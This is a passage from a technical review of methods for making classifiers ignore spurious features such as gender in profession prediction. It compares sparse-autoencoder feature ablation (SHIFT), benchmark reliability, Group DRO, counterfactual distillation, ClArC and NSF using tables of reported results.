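The researchers who did the reanalysis concluded that the data set is too easy to show whether SHIFT is useful, not that SHIFT is a bad method. They wanted tests in which the classifier needs features that the model computes from context, such as whether a statement is deceptive. Word deletion also requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, while someone using SHIFT could discover this by reading the features. The biography experiment doesn't test that advantage, since its designers built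 the correlation with gender into the data.

### Scoring the ablation automatically

Karvonen and colleagues' automated version of SHIFT is now a benchmark called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). Its score is the share of the possible accuracy gain that ablation achieves. Before retraining, SHIFT's score was 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma. Both scores would be 1.00 after retraining, but *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't retrain the classifier.

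A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the reliance remains. Ablation scored much higher on Pythia than on Gemma, yet the average gender difference afterwards was 8 points on Pythia and only 3 on Gemma. The two-neuron example from the biographies shows how this can happen. Its classifier computes 1.8g + n − 1.4, where g is female language, n is nursing vocabulary and a positive score means "nurse". The table shows its scores when an ablation leaves all, half or none of the gender signal.

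| Gender signal left | Female nurse | Male nurse | Female professor | Male professor | Accuracy | SCR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −1.4 | 50% | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −1.4 | 75% | 0.5 |
| None | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 50% | 0 |

Removing half the signal gives a higher score than removing all of it, because removing all of it leaves the cutoff in the wrong place. Setting g to its training average of 0.5 instead of zero would change the classifier to n − 0.5 and give 100% accuracy.

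*SAEBench* covers eight versions of the task. Four use pairs of professions, such as surgeons and psychologists, with gender as the spurious feature. The other four use pairs of product categories, with review sentiment as the spurious feature. After each ablation, the procedure adds the autoencoder's error back to the activations, so the edit changes only the selected features. Most of the SAE designs tested scored lower with larger dictionaries. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time and improved with size.

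Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends against using it. One check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could construct a perfect dictionary for the 4,096 most frequent ones. At the usual setting of ten ablated features, this dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The cutoff problem could cause this, since a perfect dictionary removes the whole spurious signal while a flawed one leaves some of it.

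Across the trained SAEs, the correlation between the score and how closely the dictionary matched the true features was 0.65 with ten ablated features, but −0.64 with 500. On Gemma, scores with 500 ablated features fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. The scores are also noisy. Chanin evaluated one SAE five times with different random seeds. Given the variation between those runs, two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.031 with ten ablated features, or 0.086 with 500, to show a reliable difference.

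These findings affect other recent comparisons. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forced the direction that detects each SAE feature to agree with the direction the feature writes back. This raised SCR scores on Pythia at every sparsity level. On Gemma, it raised scores only when more than about 110 features were active at once, and slightly lowered them when fewer were active. The gains may be real, but the benchmark can't establish that the new features remove the spurious signal more completely.

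### Gender information outside the dictionary

If an SAE misses a concept entirely, ablation leaves the information in the error term. Even an error that accounts for a small share of the variance in the activations can carry a clear signal. For example, if the total variance is 1 and gender shifts the error by +0.1 for women and −0.1 for men along one direction, the shift accounts for only 1% of the variance. But if everything else varies along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.02, the two groups' means are ten standard deviations apart, and a linear classifier can separate the groups almost perfectly.

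In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested what happens when a dictionary lacks relevant features. They cut the Pythia dictionaries from 32,768 features to 4,096 and repeated the biography experiment. In another version, they fine-tuned the smaller dictionaries on 8 million tokens of text similar to five sample biographies. The last column of the table gives the gender difference in percentage points, calculated as before.

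| Dictionary and method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ablation only | 80.5 | 48.6 | 36.4 |
| Small, with retraining | 80.0 | 57.1 | 37.6 |
| Small and fine-tuned, ablation only | 89.6 | 78.8 | 4.4 |
| Small and fine-tuned, with retraining | 93.2 | 88.5 | 4.2 |

With the small general dictionaries, the classifier still labeled women as nurses much more often than it did men, and retraining didn't help. Human judgment can't have caused the failure, because Muhamed and colleagues selected the features using gender labels from the balanced set. A person could have rejected every gender feature in these dictionaries and still left the classifier relying on gender.

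Fine-tuning fixed most of the problem without enlarging the dictionaries. It also seemed to help with the full-size dictionaries, where worst-group accuracy after ablation was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for general ones. But 76.0% is also the figure Marks and colleagues reported for features that people rejected. If Muhamed and colleagues reused that figure, part of the 12.5-point gain may come from using gender labels to select the features.

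### One concept in many features

A larger dictionary can divide a concept that a smaller one represents with a single feature. A feature for female language, for example, might split into separate features for pronouns, first names, family roles and titles. Ablating a fixed number of features then removes less of the concept. *SAEBench* suggests that this splitting may explain why larger dictionaries scored lower. For most designs, the decline persisted when the researchers ablated more features, which suggests that it doesn't occur only because 20 features are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary.

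Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, produced a similar effect by averaging eight SAEs trained from different random starting weights. Each SAE supplies an eighth of the combined reconstruction, so if all eight learn a feature for female pronouns, ablating one copy removes only an eighth of that feature's contribution. With 20 ablated features, the SCR score for professors and nurses on Pythia was 0.021, compared with 0.047 for a single SAE with as many features as the eight combined. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the averaged SAEs had too many similar gender features for 20 ablations to cover.

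In another version, they trained each SAE only on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct, which discourages duplicates. The score rose to 0.066, although its margin of error overlapped with that of the single large SAE. All three scores are far below the 0.86 from the original experiment, which ablated 55 features from SAEs throughout the model, while Gadgil and colleagues ablated 20 at one layer. On the same task, removal can therefore look nearly complete or almost absent, depending on the SAEs and the number of features ablated.

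Some concepts may be harder to remove than gender because more of the text expresses them. A biography, for example, usually contains many different words about a person's work but only a few kinds of words that reveal gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that classifiers trained on Gemma's activations mostly followed profession, so the researchers reversed the task and ablated profession features to improve the prediction of gender. For professors and nurses, the best SAE raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83%, but the predictions still matched profession in 65% of cases. By the same formula as before, profession still moved the predictions by 30 points. For architects and journalists, it moved them by 10. When the researchers removed gender from Pythia, the best SAEs left only 4 and 6 points for the same pairs. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ.

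### Features that miss some cases

People usually judge an SAE feature by reading texts that activate it, but these examples can't show which relevant texts the feature misses. To measure how often features miss such texts, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated each feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate it.

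They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma. Of 1,347 features that scored as highly interpretable on an automatic test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were good matches, human judges compared the original examples with 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature. The judges rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

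Most interpretable features passed, and only 6% missed half or more of the similar texts. But Tian and colleagues could test only about a fifth of the features they sampled. They excluded features that were rarely active and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, so the results may not represent the whole dictionary. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, which suggests that enlarging the dictionary is not enough to fix missing concepts.

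One cause of missed cases is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature already includes its direction. Suppose the word "actress" adds two perpendicular directions of length 1 to the activations, one for female and one for acting. An SAE could represent the word with a separate feature for each direction, for a total activation of 2. It could also learn a single "actress" feature that points along the sum of the two directions, which would give an equally good reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. SAE training penalizes total activation, so it favors the combined feature, and the general "female" feature then does not activate on this word.

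Ablating the "female" feature would leave the gender information in the "actress" feature untouched. A person would probably, and reasonably, keep the "actress" feature in a classifier of professions, since acting is a profession. But the classifier could still use that feature to detect women.

If a gender feature is active on 95% of the words it should detect, and misses occur independently, a biography with ten such words has a 40% chance of containing at least one miss. The classifier averages activations over the biography, so one miss leaves only a weak trace. But if the misses follow a pattern, such as always occurring on the same name, the classifier could learn to use them.

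### Correlated stand-ins

This problem predates sparse autoencoders. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors by finding a direction that separated words like "he" and "she" and removing it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the gender information remained. "Nurse" no longer leaned toward explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had also leaned female before the correction.

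Using only the corrected word vectors, a clustering program separated the 500 words that had originally leaned most strongly female from the 500 that had leaned most strongly male with 92.5% accuracy. The correction had set each word's position along the gender direction to zero, which lowered the bias score on the standard measure, but the words still had the same neighbors.

Later methods gave stronger guarantees. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel and colleagues repeatedly trained a linear classifier to predict gender and removed the direction it used, until no linear classifier could predict gender. Belrose and colleagues (2023) then found a formula, *LEACE*, that does this in one step with the smallest possible change to the vectors. It makes the average vector the same for both genders, so linear classifiers can't use the vectors to predict gender.

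Nonlinear computation may still recover the concept. If two activations differ for women and agree for men, as in an XOR, each can have the same average for both genders, yet a later layer of the network can compute gender from them. The guarantee would be enough for a linear classifier like the one in the biography experiment. But applying the formula requires gender labels, and on the fully ambiguous set it would also erase profession, because every nurse there is a woman and every professor is a man.

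Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose a core feature c and two spurious features, s₁ and s₂, always have the same value in training, and weight decay gives each a weight of 1. If someone removes s₁ and retrains the model so that the weights have the same total, c and s₂ each get a weight of 1.5. On an input where only s₂ is misleading, the original model computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and answers correctly. The retrained model computes 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, which favors neither class.

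In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found this effect in image networks. In one of their data sets, the task was to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object usually matched the class. Several methods that reduced reliance on one of these cues increased reliance on the other. They proposed training a separate final layer for each kind of image alteration and combining the layers. This reduced reliance on several cues at once, but someone had to know which kinds of alteration to use.

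SHIFT offers some protection, because a person reviews all the influential features and can reject several spurious ones at once. But the classifier's weights change during retraining, and a feature that was too weak to make the first list may become important. Running the attribution step again on the retrained classifier would show whether this has happened. A test that measures only gender would miss a new reliance on something else, such as the length or style of the biography.

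### Damage to core features

Because SAE features have gaps, people have a reason to ablate more of them, which increases the risk of removing something useful. There may be no fully satisfactory choice for the "actress" feature, because keeping it lets the model still use gender, while ablating it removes evidence about the person's work. In the nurse task, a feature that looks female-related might also respond to "maternity ward", which may be the best evidence of nursing in a few biographies.

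In the original experiment, the average damage seems to have been small. After SHIFT and retraining, the Pythia classifier was as accurate as one trained on the balanced set with all features intact. Most biographies probably contain several clues to the profession, so the classifier can use the others when one is removed. Average accuracy can't show whether the ablation harmed predictions for the few biographies where the classifier depended on a removed feature.

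Karvonen and colleagues designed a second benchmark, Targeted Probe Perturbation, to measure such side effects. It ablates the features most important for recognizing one class, such as dentists, and compares the harm to the dentist classifier with the harm to classifiers for other professions. Chanin found this benchmark unreliable too. On the artificial data, its score with ten ablated features was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how closely a dictionary matched the true features.

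When some group labels are available, researchers can check for damage more directly by training a new classifier on a balanced set after the ablation. If it does worse than one trained on the original activations, the ablation has removed core information. If it does equally well but a classifier retrained on the ambiguous set does not, the core information is still there and the second classifier is relying on something else. With Muhamed and colleagues' small dictionaries, accuracy after retraining was only 80.0%, which could suggest damage to core features, but the 38-point gender difference shows that much of the original reliance remained.

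## Can human judgment of features replace group labels?

Group labels can guide training as well as test its result. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the best-known method that trains on them, lowers the loss of whichever group the model currently handles worst. If group g contains n_g examples and ℓ is the loss on one example, it chooses the model weights θ to solve

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

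A group of 25 examples therefore counts as much as a group of 475. In practice, the procedure trains on every group at each step and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. A large network can memorize the rare examples, which leaves almost no loss in any group for the objective to reduce. To prevent this, Sagawa and colleagues, who developed this version, used strong weight decay and stopped training early.

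### When the informative groups are empty

In the ambiguous set from the linear example, the core feature c and the spurious feature s always agree, so only two of the four groups contain examples, and each group label repeats the class label. As in ordinary training, the loss in each group depends only on w_c + w_s, so the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) give the same value of the Group DRO objective, regardless of how the groups are weighted.

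A person's judgment that s is irrelevant doesn't depend on how often s and c disagree. Penalizing w_s or setting s to zero immediately favors (2, 0). This is how SHIFT could work when the only biographies were of male professors and female nurses.

The two features still have to be separable in some way. A mask separates them by location. In SHIFT, Marks and colleagues relied on sparse autoencoders trained on general text, where some nurses are men and most women aren't nurses. An autoencoder trained only on the ambiguous biographies would be unlikely to learn separate features for gender and profession, since one combined feature could represent both with a lower sparsity penalty. SHIFT therefore probably needed exceptions to the correlation in the autoencoders' training data, though they didn't have to be labeled.

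### What people have to supply

| Input | Amount in one experiment | Information it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels | 4,795 for the Waterbirds training set | The value of the spurious feature in each example |
| Annotation masks | 52,521 images in Salient-ImageNet | The location of irrelevant content in each image |
| Verdicts on SAE features | 67 for Pythia, 46 for Gemma | Which internal features to ignore in every input |
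| Verdicts on altered images | About 4,000 for a set of 1,000 images | Whether a change that flips the prediction also changes the true class |

An annotator can often assign a group label with a quick yes-or-no answer but has to draw a mask. Heo and colleagues call marking regions by hand laborious, though software can mark them when an artifact is easy to recognize. Salient-ImageNet reached its size by using maps of where individual neurons were active and having people approve the irrelevant regions.

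Reading the excerpts for an SAE feature takes longer than recording a group label, but the number of features doesn't grow with the number of training examples. The savings depend on already having an autoencoder, which takes a lot of computing to train. Methods that use verdicts on altered images, such as the one from Bender and colleagues, need more judgments as the training set grows. In one recent comparison, that method generated four altered versions of every training and validation image, so a human teacher would have made four times as many judgments as someone recording group labels.

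Group labels and human judgments of features also set different requirements for the model. Group DRO, which uses group labels, allows a model to use the background as long as it does well on every group. Training on a human judgment that the background is unwanted discourages the model from using it, even where using it would do no harm.

### The gradient penalty against Group DRO

Heo and colleagues included Group DRO in their 2023 experiments. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

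| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |

The gradient penalty did better than Group DRO on all three data sets, but two of the comparisons don't test whether masks can replace group labels. The groups were the ten digits on Decoy-MNIST, and healthy and diseased leaves on Plant, so the group labels didn't identify the decoy or the background.

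ISIC was the only dataset where the groups combined the diagnosis with the presence of a colored patch. The gradient penalty beat Group DRO by 1.7 points there, which is small given that accuracy on the cancerous images alone varied by at least four points between runs. Its average accuracy was clearly higher, at 76.4% against 66.6%. Even on ISIC, one of the four possible groups is empty, because no cancerous image has a patch. Heo and colleagues call the comparison unfair to Group DRO, since a mask for every example carries more information than a group label.

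Another problem with the Decoy-MNIST result is that Group DRO raised average accuracy from 15.1% to 64.1%, although its group labels contained no information about the decoy. Some of this gain may come from choosing settings by accuracy on validation images in which the decoy indicated a wrong digit. This favors models that ignore the decoy, whatever the training method.

It is also unclear which method produced these figures. The second table lists 64.1% average and 28.1% worst-group accuracy for the gradient penalty, but the main table lists the same numbers for Group DRO. One of the tables has probably assigned them to the wrong method.

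### Five methods with eight examples per rare group

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender ran a broader comparison of how correction methods perform when data are scarce and the correlation is strong. Most of their data sets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. Each rare group had eight images for training and two for validation.

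They trained an 18-layer image network on each data set in the ordinary way and then tried to correct it with five methods:

- Group DRO, which needs group labels for all training and validation images.
- Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the final layer on a small set with equally large groups. It needs enough group labels to build that set.
- P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which need group labels for a representative sample to find the artifact's direction.
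- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the method from Bender and colleagues that adds altered images to the training set. It needs a teacher to judge those images, but no group labels.

Only CFKD can work when the correlation is perfect. Group DRO and DFR need examples from every group, and the ClArC methods need at least one class that contains images both with and without the artifact.

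In the "symmetric" versions below, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of images from both classes, which left two rare groups. In the "asymmetric" versions, one class was split evenly on the spurious feature, which left one rare group. In Squares, the brightness of small squares decides the class, and background brightness is the spurious feature. The spurious feature was watermark opacity for smiling faces, gender for blond hair, and the hospital's color cast for tissue slides. The follicle images kept their natural correlation with size and had larger groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy with correct group labels.

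| Data set | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
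| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD had the highest mean. Its lead was larger in accuracy averaged over the groups, where it reached 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC and 71.3% for Group DRO. It failed on the asymmetric tissue slides, and Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why. They lacked the expertise to tell whether the altered slides were realistic or which class they belonged to.

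This is weaker support for human judgment than it seems, because the teacher that judged the altered images was a model, not a person. That model was trained on data with groups of equal size, and building such data normally requires group labels. A human teacher might do as well on smiles, which are easy to judge, but judging the tissue slides would require a pathologist.

RR-ClArC used the same group labels as Group DRO and had higher worst-group accuracy on seven of the nine data sets. With so few rare examples, using the labels to locate the spurious feature inside the model seems to work better than using them to reweight the loss. But the design put Group DRO and DFR at a disadvantage. Researchers normally use Group DRO from the start of training, but here it was applied to finished networks. Seven of the nine networks already classified every training image correctly, so Group DRO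 had little loss left to reduce. DFR works best with held-out images, but here it had to reuse the training images. Its best worst-group result was on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network hadn't memorized them all.

### Group labels hidden in model selection

A method that trains without group labels may still depend on them when researchers choose its settings. Viviano and colleagues got their best results by tuning on X-rays in which the spurious correlation was reversed, and Dembinsky and colleagues tuned on the test set. Both tuning procedures required data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label as it did in training.

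A few group labels may not be enough to choose the better model. With two rare groups and two validation images in each, a model that classifies half of all rare images correctly has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If researchers compare 20 such models with independent errors, there is a 72% chance that at least one does. A much better model, with 90% accuracy on rare images, has a 34% chance of missing at least one of the four, so the selection can easily favor a worse model.

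Delzer and Bender found that the model with the best validation score did not always have the best test accuracy. On the follicle data, the P-ClArC model they chose by validation score had 76.6% test accuracy averaged over the groups. The same settings with a different way of computing the artifact's direction would have given 81.1%. The problem was worse for methods with many settings, such as RR-ClArC, whose best settings varied widely between data sets. Group DRO had only one setting to search over, which probably made its results more stable.

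CFKD based its stopping point for training on how often the teacher agreed that an altered image had really changed class. A person could supply this measure without knowing group labels, but its reliability depends on the teacher's judgment.

SHIFT has few settings to tune, and using balanced data to choose Gemma's layer made the starting point worse without tuning the correction itself. The judges' prior knowledge was a less visible source of information. Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves after building a data set in which gender predicted profession, so they knew which kind of feature to look for, unlike someone working with an unfamiliar classifier.

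### Can people recognize a problem they don't know about?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants saw predictions from dog breed classifiers, some of which relied on a spurious signal, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for use. The researchers told only one of the two groups of participants about possible spurious signals.

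Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. SmoothGrad produces a heatmap by averaging input gradients over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images. The third kind ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives median ratings. An effective explanation should produce low ratings for the spurious models.

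| Explanation | Uninformed: normal model | Uninformed: spurious model | Informed: normal model | Informed: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led uninformed participants to reject the spurious models. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating was one point lower for the spurious models than for the normal model, so these methods may have raised some suspicion. Among informed participants, only those with TCAV gave the spurious models a median rating below the midpoint of the scale.

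Adebayo and colleagues also compared explanations without human judges. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to images from one class. They called a model spurious if adding the same signal to an image from another class switched the prediction to the first class more than 85% of the time. They then measured how similar two heatmaps were on a scale where values above 0.75 count as high and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak.

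For hand X-rays with a tag, input gradients from the spurious model had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. Input gradients from a normal model, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.56 on the same images. A heatmap could therefore lead someone to reject a sound model. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew to look for it.

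On images without the tag, the input gradients of the two models had a similarity of only 0.37, so the heatmaps differed. But this difference is useful only to someone with a normal model for comparison. TCAV has a more obvious limit, since it tests only the concepts a user has thought of. When the tag wasn't on the list, the scores for the other concepts didn't reveal the problem.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare types of explanation when the spurious signal is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective. But an explanation can contain enough information to identify a problem without making the problem obvious to a person.

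SHIFT might do better than these methods because it shows people a list of features with example texts, and a feature for female pronouns is easy to recognize in a profession classifier. The study by Adebayo and colleagues didn't include SAE features. A fair test would give the list to people who don't know which correlation the researchers created.

### How much do the judges agree?

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that feature labels may vary between annotators and between tasks, but the SHIFT results are based on one set of judgments per model. Their separate survey of feature interpretability suggests one source of disagreement. The raters, who were machine learning researchers, often labeled a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. A judge who makes this mistake could miss a spurious feature that reflects writing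 style.

The choice of judge can matter a lot. In the text classifiers from Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, a stricter rule reduced bias that the crowd workers' verdicts had left in place or even increased. Language models aren't yet an obvious replacement for human judges, since Karvonen and colleagues measured moderate agreement between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people.

Missing a few unwanted features may do little harm, unless they are among the strongest. Suppose gender and profession start with equally strong signals, and gender is spread over many equally strong features in perpendicular directions. If a judge wrongly keeps a fraction q of the gender features and the classifier retrains on the ambiguous set with weight decay, gender contributes q/(1 + q) of the score. That share is 9% if the judge misses one gender feature in ten, and 23% if the judge misses three in ten.

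A wrong judgment of a feature affects every input that activates the feature, rather than the one example affected by a wrong group label. But when a rare group has only eight training images, one wrong label changes an eighth of the group.

### Features whose relevance is disputed

People sometimes disagree about whether a feature is unwanted without any of them being mistaken. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as one with no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data, and say that deciding which signals qualify requires domain expertise. This approach works well for a hospital tag, but less well for a feature whose connection to the task is one the designers don't want the model to use.

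Follicle size is real though imperfect evidence of a follicle's stage, because growing follicles tend to be larger. The color cast that a hospital leaves on its tissue slides can also be informative. If one hospital screens healthy people and another specializes in treating breast cancer, a slide from the second is more likely to contain cancer. Whether people should judge the color cast to be unwanted therefore depends on where the model will be used. A model used only in those two hospitals might reasonably take it into account, but a model used elsewhere should not.

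Group labels don't resolve such disputes, since someone must choose which attribute defines the groups. They also can't correct a misleading outcome in the data. In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma died less often because they received intensive care. Group DRO can change how much those records count, but the records still don't show what would have happened without that care, which is information a doctor can supply.

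When experts disagree about whether a model should use a feature, researchers can apply a soft penalty instead of ablating the feature, so the model can still use it to some extent if it helps enough. They can also train one model with the feature and one without it, then compare their errors on data from the setting where they plan to use the model. The comparison helps show whether the feature improves accuracy, which is part of the dispute, but a feature such as gender may be unacceptable even if it does.

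### Using judgments to infer groups

People can also use their judgments to create group labels. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which ClArC uses to find artifacts, clusters images by their heatmaps. A person decides which clusters reflect a spurious feature and gives all the images in a cluster the same label. One judgment can then label hundreds of images, and methods such as Group DRO can use these labels.

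Delzer and Bender tried this on all nine data sets and obtained usable labels for five. The table gives mean worst-group accuracy on those five, which was 22.3% without correction.

| Method | Correct group labels | Labels from SpRAy |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 44.0 | 38.6 |
| Group DRO | 51.2 | 48.7 |
| P-ClArC | 52.0 | 41.1 |
| RR-ClArC | 57.8 | 48.4 |

The inferred labels preserved much of the improvement, but individual results were erratic. On the symmetric smiling faces, Group DRO reached 40.8% with inferred labels and 4.8% with correct ones. The inferred labels can't have been better than the correct ones, so the difference probably came from chance in choosing the model.

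Nearly all of SpRAy's labels were correct on the simple squares. On the symmetric smiling faces, it assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on the faces was 12.6%. Another RR-ClArC model trained with the same labels would have done about as well as the best one trained with correct labels, but the mislabeled validation images hid this.

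The clusters sometimes reflected other features. On the blond hair data, they often followed background color instead of gender, and on the tissue slides, a few images with a black bar stood out more than the color cast. These could be real spurious features that nobody had planned to study. But automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand, and they knew what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their results.

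The activation of a rejected SAE feature could serve a similar purpose. If a person rejects a feature for female pronouns, software could use it to find biographies of women in a large unlabeled collection. People could then label the professions in a small sample of these and use them to fill the groups that were empty in the original data. This would take far less labeling than recording the gender and profession in every biography.

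### Methods that use neither input

Other methods infer the rare groups from the model's behavior, without group labels or human judgments. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF). It assumes that the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature, so when the two point to different classes, the example will look more like the wrong class.

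In their simplified model, the label y and the spurious feature a are each −1 or +1, and they agree with probability ρ. An example's activations are (B·a, y) plus noise, where B is the strength of the spurious feature compared with the core one. The average activations for class y are ((2ρ − 1)B·y, y). Ignoring noise, an example with a = −y lies closer to the other class's average when

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

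With a 95% correlation, this holds whenever B is above 1.05. NSF therefore treats examples that are closer to another class's average as the rare group. It averages the rare and common groups with equal weight to estimate what the class would look like without the correlation. It then rescales the activations to bring each example closer to that estimate and retrains the final classifier with equal numbers of rare and common examples.

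The table gives worst-group accuracy. The task in MultiNLI is to determine how two sentences relate, and the spurious feature is negation words. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is mentions of demographic groups. CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
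| Ordinary training | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 | 31.2 |
| NSF | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 | 70.2 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 74.5 |

NSF came close to Group DRO on Waterbirds and beat it by almost ten points on CivilComments, but was behind on the other three datasets. The "None" in its row needs a qualification, because NSF learns its rescaling from validation data. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class when they built the Waterbirds validation set. NSF doesn't read the background labels, but it benefits from their use in building that set.

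The assumption about strength also matters. When Li and colleagues swapped the roles of hair color and gender in the celebrity faces, so that gender became the label, ordinary training already reached 90.6%. NSF raised this by only 1.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.8. If B is too small, no example crosses to the wrong side, and NSF finds no rare group in that class. NSF also finds no rare group on a fully ambiguous set, whatever the value of B, because the two features never disagree there.
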